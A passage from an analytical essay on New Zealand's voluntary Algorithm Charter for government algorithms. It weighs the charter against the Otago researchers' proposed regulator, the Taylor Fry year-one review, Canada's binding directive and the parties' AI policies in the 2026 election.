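But waiting makes sense only if it produces evidence, and the charter was poorly designed for that. Officials had warned from the start that its progress would be hard to monitor. The quarterly list would at least have recorded which new tools agencies were adopting. Without it, the main source of evidence was the one-year review, which officials planned to base on feedback from agencies and civil society. A small body that kept a register and published an annual report would have gathered more evidence, even with no power to refuse anything.

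A regulator would also have taken time to set up. But the charter, which was meant to be "immediate action", took 13 months, including delays caused by the pandemic. When ministers endorsed the charter in June 2019, they agreed that the work could lead to regulation of both public and private algorithms, and asked for an indicative timeline. The Government Chief Digital Officer agreed to prepare one as part of existing work with the World Economic Forum. Stats NZ did not mention the timeline in the body of its February or July 2020 briefings.

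### Could existing bodies do the job?

In February 2020 Stats NZ gave a second reason for not creating a new body, that agencies were already accountable for their decisions. The head of each department was responsible for its decisions, including those made with algorithms, and answered to the State Services Commissioner. The stocktake had shown that agencies mostly used algorithms within existing services, so people could complain through those services' usual processes. They could also go to the Ombudsman or, about their personal information, to the Privacy Commissioner.

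This arrangement usefully makes one person clearly responsible. If a regulator approved a tool that later did harm, the chief executive could cite the approval in their defence. The Otago researchers also accepted that governments should make full use of existing laws and avoid overlapping regimes. They referred to a House of Lords committee that had studied AI in Britain and preferred to rely on each sector's existing regulators.

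They nevertheless saw three obstacles in New Zealand. An agency with a new algorithm would have to deal separately with the Privacy Commissioner, the Human Rights Commission and perhaps Stats NZ, a problem they called diffuseness. The extra work could overstretch those bodies. It was also unclear whether any of them had the expertise to check a model for accuracy or bias, which was far from their usual work.

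A government could remove all three obstacles by choosing one existing body to lead and giving it money and data scientists. The researchers allowed for this option, so they disagreed with officials less than the phrase "new regulator" suggests. But the February briefing relied on the Ombudsman and the Privacy Commissioner without proposing more staff or new duties for either.

Relying on complaints also did not address the Otago project's concern that harm to whole groups could go undetected. InternetNZ raised a related problem with the tools people use to investigate government decisions. These tools are based on the assumption that an official made the decision and can explain it, so they may work less well when an algorithm contributes to the decision.

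The intelligence agencies offered a better example of existing oversight. Their heads told Stats NZ that the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security already supervised their algorithms rigorously enough. If they were right, an existing watchdog can take on algorithms. But the Inspector-General is independent and specialises in the agencies it oversees, which is close to what the Otago researchers wanted for the rest of government. Stats NZ acknowledged in the same briefing that some agencies had no comparable guidance or oversight.

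### Cost and innovation

The agencies objected most persistently to the workload. They would have to review tools that had been running for years, using staff they needed for other things. Some argued that a broad charter would delay analytical work and could even reduce transparency, because the public would struggle to find the important algorithms among many trivial ones. The argument about transparency has some merit. Inland Revenue, for example, later said that most of its algorithms were business rules prescribed by legislation, and a document on each would tell people little.

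The Otago researchers had pointed out that few algorithms were in use. A regulator would carry out about 11 reviews a year if it reviewed each of the 32 algorithms in the stocktake every three years, or 32 if it reviewed them annually. Stats NZ's own figures support the researchers' point. Officials told Shaw in February 2020 that a charter limited to operational algorithms would cover between one and six per agency. In a September 2021 memorandum, released alongside Stats NZ's *Meeting with Professor Juliet Gerrard* (2020), the Ministry of Social Development reported that it was using only one algorithm, the model that refers school-leavers for support.

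These numbers are not quite conclusive, because the two sides often counted different things. Agencies objected most strongly to covering every algorithm, including simple business rules, which the Otago definition would leave out. Stats NZ also considered a charter for everything except business rules, and thought this was similar to the Otago approach. Most agencies found even that too broad unless it was introduced in stages. The stocktake also had gaps. Each algorithm on a regulator's list would need an assessment, a report and repeat checks. The researchers expected the Ministry of Social Development's in-house questionnaire alone to be a "significant task" for developers, though not onerous enough to stifle innovation.

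Most submitters who discussed innovation did not think it conflicted with transparency, and some thought openness would improve the models. A few agreed with the agencies that a very prescriptive charter could hinder innovation. Neither side had much evidence. Officials did not give Shaw an estimate of the cost per algorithm or an example of a project that oversight would have stopped, and the Otago researchers had not estimated what their regulator would cost. The New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties acknowledged that its own proposals would "introduce both cost and delay", but thought the threat to people's liberties justified both.

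The agencies' worries had more influence because the charter was voluntary. Stats NZ wanted as many signatures as possible, so an agency that disliked the terms could threaten not to sign, and some did. Under a mandated plan, ministers could have heard the same objections and then decided which algorithms to cover.

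## What the voluntary measures have delivered and how they are judged

Stats NZ had promised to review the charter after a year, and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to do it. The findings appear in data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021). Two consultants interviewed 14 agencies and ten outside experts, including Colin Gavaghan, and sent questionnaires to other agencies. By then 27 agencies, more than half of all government departments, had signed the charter, up from 21 at its launch.

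Stats NZ's terms of reference for the review excluded the charter's wording, its voluntary nature and any evaluation of outcomes. The consultants, Taylor Fry, could therefore find out what agencies had done, but not whether their algorithms had become fairer or more accurate. Yet the review was the main source of the evidence that officials had wanted before designing a regulator.

The police, one of the signatories, had also hired Taylor Fry in 2020 to list their algorithms and advise on best practice, according to a September 2021 memorandum that the government released with Stats NZ's *Aide memoire to the Minister of Statistics* (2020). Taylor Fry then used the police stocktake as an example of good practice in its review of the charter.

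### What agencies had and had not done

Most signatories had changed something partly because of the charter. They typically started by listing their algorithms and rating the risks, and some published the results. The Ministry of Justice listed three on its website, all of which help it collect unpaid fines and similar debts, and rated them all low risk. Other agencies set up ethics committees, hired staff or asked software suppliers harder questions about how their models worked. In some agencies, executives had taken notice of the charter, which made it easier for data teams to raise concerns early.

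Some agencies had chosen a simpler, less accurate model over a complex one because people could oversee it more easily. That may be sensible, but it means more wrong predictions. The charter lets an agency make this trade-off alone, whereas an outside body would have seen the accuracy figures under the Otago proposal.

Few agencies had applied specific commitments to specific algorithms, and Taylor Fry wrote that the more complex tasks, such as identifying and managing bias, were "yet to be addressed". Some agencies lacked the expertise to measure bias and had no obvious place to get help. Taylor Fry interviewed the Department of Corrections, but published no error rates for RoC*RoI or any other algorithm.

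Many agencies also did not know how to put the commitment to a Māori perspective into practice. Few experts could advise them, and agencies kept asking the same people, often without paying them. One expert thought officials' poor understanding of Māori data sovereignty made it harder to help. Each agency was using scarce expertise on similar questions, which is a practical argument for some kind of central body, even one without powers.

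The review also examined the officials' decision to let agencies rate their own risks. Some agencies complained that the risk matrix was too easy to "game". When agencies shared case studies, some worried that the agency responsible for a key algorithm had underestimated its risk. Taylor Fry did not establish who was right, but the agencies raising the concern had less reason than outside critics to exaggerate it.

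The review found that most signatories did not consider the charter a significant burden, and no agency reported that it had stifled innovation. These findings support the charter's defenders, but they are weak evidence of what full compliance would cost, because agencies had not yet done most of the expensive work.

One agency that made sophisticated use of algorithms had not signed the Algorithm Charter because it feared it lacked the resources to comply. Taylor Fry did not name the agency but thought it might have overestimated the effort. It was almost certainly the Customs Service, the only one of the 14 agencies interviewed that was missing from Stats NZ's September 2021 list of signatories. The agency told Taylor Fry it was considering signing in the near future, but Customs is still not on the government's published list.

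### What became of the recommendations

Taylor Fry scored its suggestions for importance and ease on a scale of 1 to 5, with 5 the highest. An annually updated public register scored 4 for importance and 2 for ease. An oversight body scored 4 for importance and 1 for ease. It would advise agencies and could receive complaints, but Taylor Fry did not suggest letting it refuse permission for an algorithm. Some experts also proposed non-binding audits, modelled on the five-yearly checks that Archives New Zealand makes of public record keeping, which scored 3 for importance and 1 for ease.

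Taylor Fry argued that stricter enforcement need not hinder innovation and might be necessary to keep public support for government algorithms. Most agencies thought the charter could move slowly towards stricter enforcement, although in 2019 they had shown little interest in mandatory rules. Their experience with the charter may have reassured them, but it had required little of them so far.

The review is dated December 2021 but seems to have reached the public months later. In August 2022, a member of the public called it "recently released" when he asked Stats NZ for its follow-up plans (Scott, 2022, *Algorithm Charter Review response*).

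The government later acted on some of the advice. Taylor Fry had called the risk matrix simplistic and suggested a more detailed assessment, perhaps based on Canada's. In late 2023 Stats NZ published an Algorithm Impact Assessment toolkit, which takes staff through questions about an algorithm's purpose, data and possible harms. The toolkit should help an agency that wants to find problems, but it has the same weakness as the Ministry of Social Development's PHRaE questionnaire, because the agency assesses its own project.

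The register made less progress. In October 2026 the Green Party was still promising to create public registers of the AI systems that agencies use, along with audits of high-risk algorithms.

### The bodies that took on parts of the job

In 2019, before the charter existed, the Government Chief Data Steward set up a Data Ethics Advisory Group, chaired by Juliet Gerrard, the Prime Minister's chief science advisor. Agencies could ask it for ethical advice on new uses of data. The group had no power to call in a project, and the projects it saw were already "relatively well progressed", which is a late stage for raising basic objections.

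In June 2020 Stats NZ told the minister that interest was steady, the group had a small backlog and demand would probably grow. In May 2021 Stats NZ reported that an external review had found "relatively low uptake" by agencies, both in seeking the group's advice and in following it. Gerrard had resigned by then. The group had wanted its advice to go to ministers as well as officials, partly to give it more standing. The group also felt it was not fully supporting the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, and it had only one Māori representative.

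The central group's history is the clearest evidence against relying on advice alone. Few agencies were willing to use the group, and an agency with a doubtful project could choose not to consult it. Advisers can influence a willing agency, as the police panel did when it raised concerns about the roadside algorithm.

In May 2022, after news reports that the group was inactive, the Privacy Foundation (2022), an advocacy organisation, accused the government of letting its ethics oversight stagnate while it sought wider data powers in a new Data and Statistics Bill. David Clark, then the Minister of Statistics, had pointed to other support for agencies, including PHRaE, but the foundation called those frameworks insufficient.

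By then officials had been considering something stronger. On 4 August 2021 Stats NZ gave Clark a briefing called "Establishing a Data Ethics Commissioner Function". The powers it proposed are not public. Clark withheld the whole briefing in a July 2022 letter, *Official Information Act request* (2022), because its contents were "under active consideration".

After discussing the commissioner briefing with officials, Clark asked about Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Stats NZ replied in September 2021 that the centre had about 50 staff and advised on how to use and regulate data and AI, but did not regulate them itself. Clark wanted a body with a strong public identity that would promote innovation as well as ethics and could take on "regulatory functions over time". This fits what officials had said in 2019, that choosing voluntary measures did not rule out a regulator later.

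Two years later, the Office of the Minister of Statistics asked Cabinet to agree on the objective and work programme of an interim centre. Its paper, *Establishment of the Interim Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023), describes the centre as a "crucial first step" towards a formal one. Labour lost the general election in October 2023, and a coalition led by the National Party took over. The idea of a central body returned in the 2026 campaign as an opposition promise to create an AI office.

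### Comparison with the proposed regulator

| What the Otago regulator would have done | Nearest voluntary equivalent |
|---|---|
| Publish guidance | Stats NZ's charter guidance and assessment toolkit; principles for public service AI |
| Review a tool before use | The agency's own risk rating and assessment |
| Keep a register | Lists that some agencies publish of their own algorithms |
| Publish an annual report | None |
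| Monitor tools in use | Peer review that each agency arranges for itself |
| Refuse permission | None, though an agency can drop its own project |

The voluntary measures are closest to the Otago proposal on guidance and furthest from it on independent checks. Agencies have plenty of guidance, and in 2021 their main complaint was that it was too general. Stats NZ said in its terms of reference for the review that there was no formal process for monitoring whether signatories complied.

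Ministers could direct departments to send their lists to one office for publication. The lack of a register is therefore harder to defend than the lack of a power to refuse, since such a power raises questions about cost and democratic control.

The Privacy Act 2020 strengthened the Privacy Commissioner's powers by allowing the office to issue compliance notices, which can order a public or private agency to act. Parliament also funded the office to be more proactive. This partly answers the Otago researchers' complaint about weak remedies. But the notices enforce privacy law, and an agency can handle personal information lawfully while using a model that makes more mistakes about Māori than about other people. One expert Taylor Fry interviewed noted that people could take privacy complaints to the Privacy Commissioner but had no similar place to take complaints about an algorithm.

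### Canada's binding rules

Canada's approach falls between a voluntary charter and a new regulator. Its directive on automated decisions comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that already sets management rules for the federal public service. Departments must assess a system's likely impact before using it, and publish the result. Systems with greater impact need stronger safeguards, such as peer review by qualified experts and a human decision-maker. Systems in the highest impact category need the Treasury Board's approval.

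Taylor Fry grouped Canada with Australia and Britain and described such frameworks as "typically not intended to be binding". That description fits the general principles each country has published, but Canadian departments must follow the directive.

The directive resembles the mandated action plan that Stats NZ considered in 2019 and set aside. A New Zealand version would have covered the Customs Service whether or not it wanted to sign. It would also have dealt with one of the main objections to the Otago proposal, because elected ministers would have made the final decision on the most serious systems, rather than an unelected regulator.

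Canada's approach would not have dealt with every problem, because departments there answer the questionnaire about their own systems and could underestimate a risk, just as New Zealand agencies might. Publication makes this easier to catch, but only if someone outside the department has the time and skill to check.

### The light-touch approach and its critics

The National-led coalition has kept to voluntary measures and existing law. A July 2024 Cabinet paper set out a light-touch approach to AI, and in early 2025 the Government Chief Digital Officer published a Public Service AI Framework, a set of principles for agencies. A national strategy followed in July 2025. News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026) describes it as a 22-page document that presents New Zealand as a "sophisticated adopter" of tools built elsewhere. The government planned no AI-specific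 law but intended to update privacy, consumer and human rights rules as needed.

Penny Simmonds, National's technology spokesperson, called the strategy "proportionate to the risks that are there". She wanted New Zealand to be a "fast follower" of good practice and warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios". National preferred to spread the work across departments rather than set up a separate AI office. David Seymour, the Minister for Regulation and leader of the ACT party, wanted someone in government to monitor developments overseas.

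This is a reasonable position for a small country that buys most of its AI from abroad. Rules written for one generation of technology can soon be out of date, and a department that knows prisons or tax may understand a tool's effects better than a general AI office. A law about outcomes also applies no matter how a decision was made. In November 2026 the Commerce Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, published guidance for businesses along these lines. Its deputy chair, Anne Callinan, said that using AI did not shift responsibility away from a business, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026). The commission was concerned with AI's effects on consumers and markets, not with regulating the technology itself.

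The argument works best where a regulator already has the powers and staff to investigate. The Commerce Commission can investigate how businesses treat consumers, but no equivalent body examines a prisoner's doubtful risk score. Simmonds's warning about hypothetical risks also has less force here, because Corrections has used RoC*RoI since the 1990s. A country that wants to be a fast follower on government algorithms has been able to copy Canada's directive since 2019.

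The New Zealand Labour Party led the government that chose the charter, but in 2026 it campaigned against National's approach. In *Making AI work for NZ* (2026), it accused National of pushing AI across the public service while cutting jobs, without being open about accountability, human oversight or long-term cost. It promised an Office of AI within the Prime Minister's department and a senior minister responsible for AI.

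RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) reported that the office would coordinate policy and develop standards, using existing resources. The regulator in the headline was a separate body for online safety, which Labour might make independent. Neither body would have the job of approving a department's predictive models. Reuben Davidson, Labour's technology spokesperson, could not say how much the plan would cost.

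Labour also wanted a person to remain accountable whenever a government decision affects someone's access to a service. Davidson called it "vital" to keep people in roles that directly affect lives. But the Otago researchers had warned that a person in charge may simply follow the algorithm's advice, and some of Taylor Fry's experts made the same point about the charter's commitment to human oversight.

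The Greens came closer to the Otago proposal. As well as registers and audits, they promised a right to challenge AI-assisted decisions and to opt out of them, and an AI office that would grow into an independent commission. News Wire did not list a power to refuse permission among the commitments. The Greens would also ban fully automated public service decisions that could make a substantive difference to people's lives. That ban would not cover RoC*RoI, because officials and judges make the final decisions. The audits would therefore matter more for tools of this kind.

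The governing coalition fell short of a majority in the election on 7 November 2026 and needed the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power (Reuters, *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count*, 2026). In *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, Oliver (2026) thought a new government was unlikely before the new year. Opportunity's negotiators included its chief of staff, Iain Lees-Galloway, who had suspended the overstayer tool in 2018 when he was Immigration Minister.
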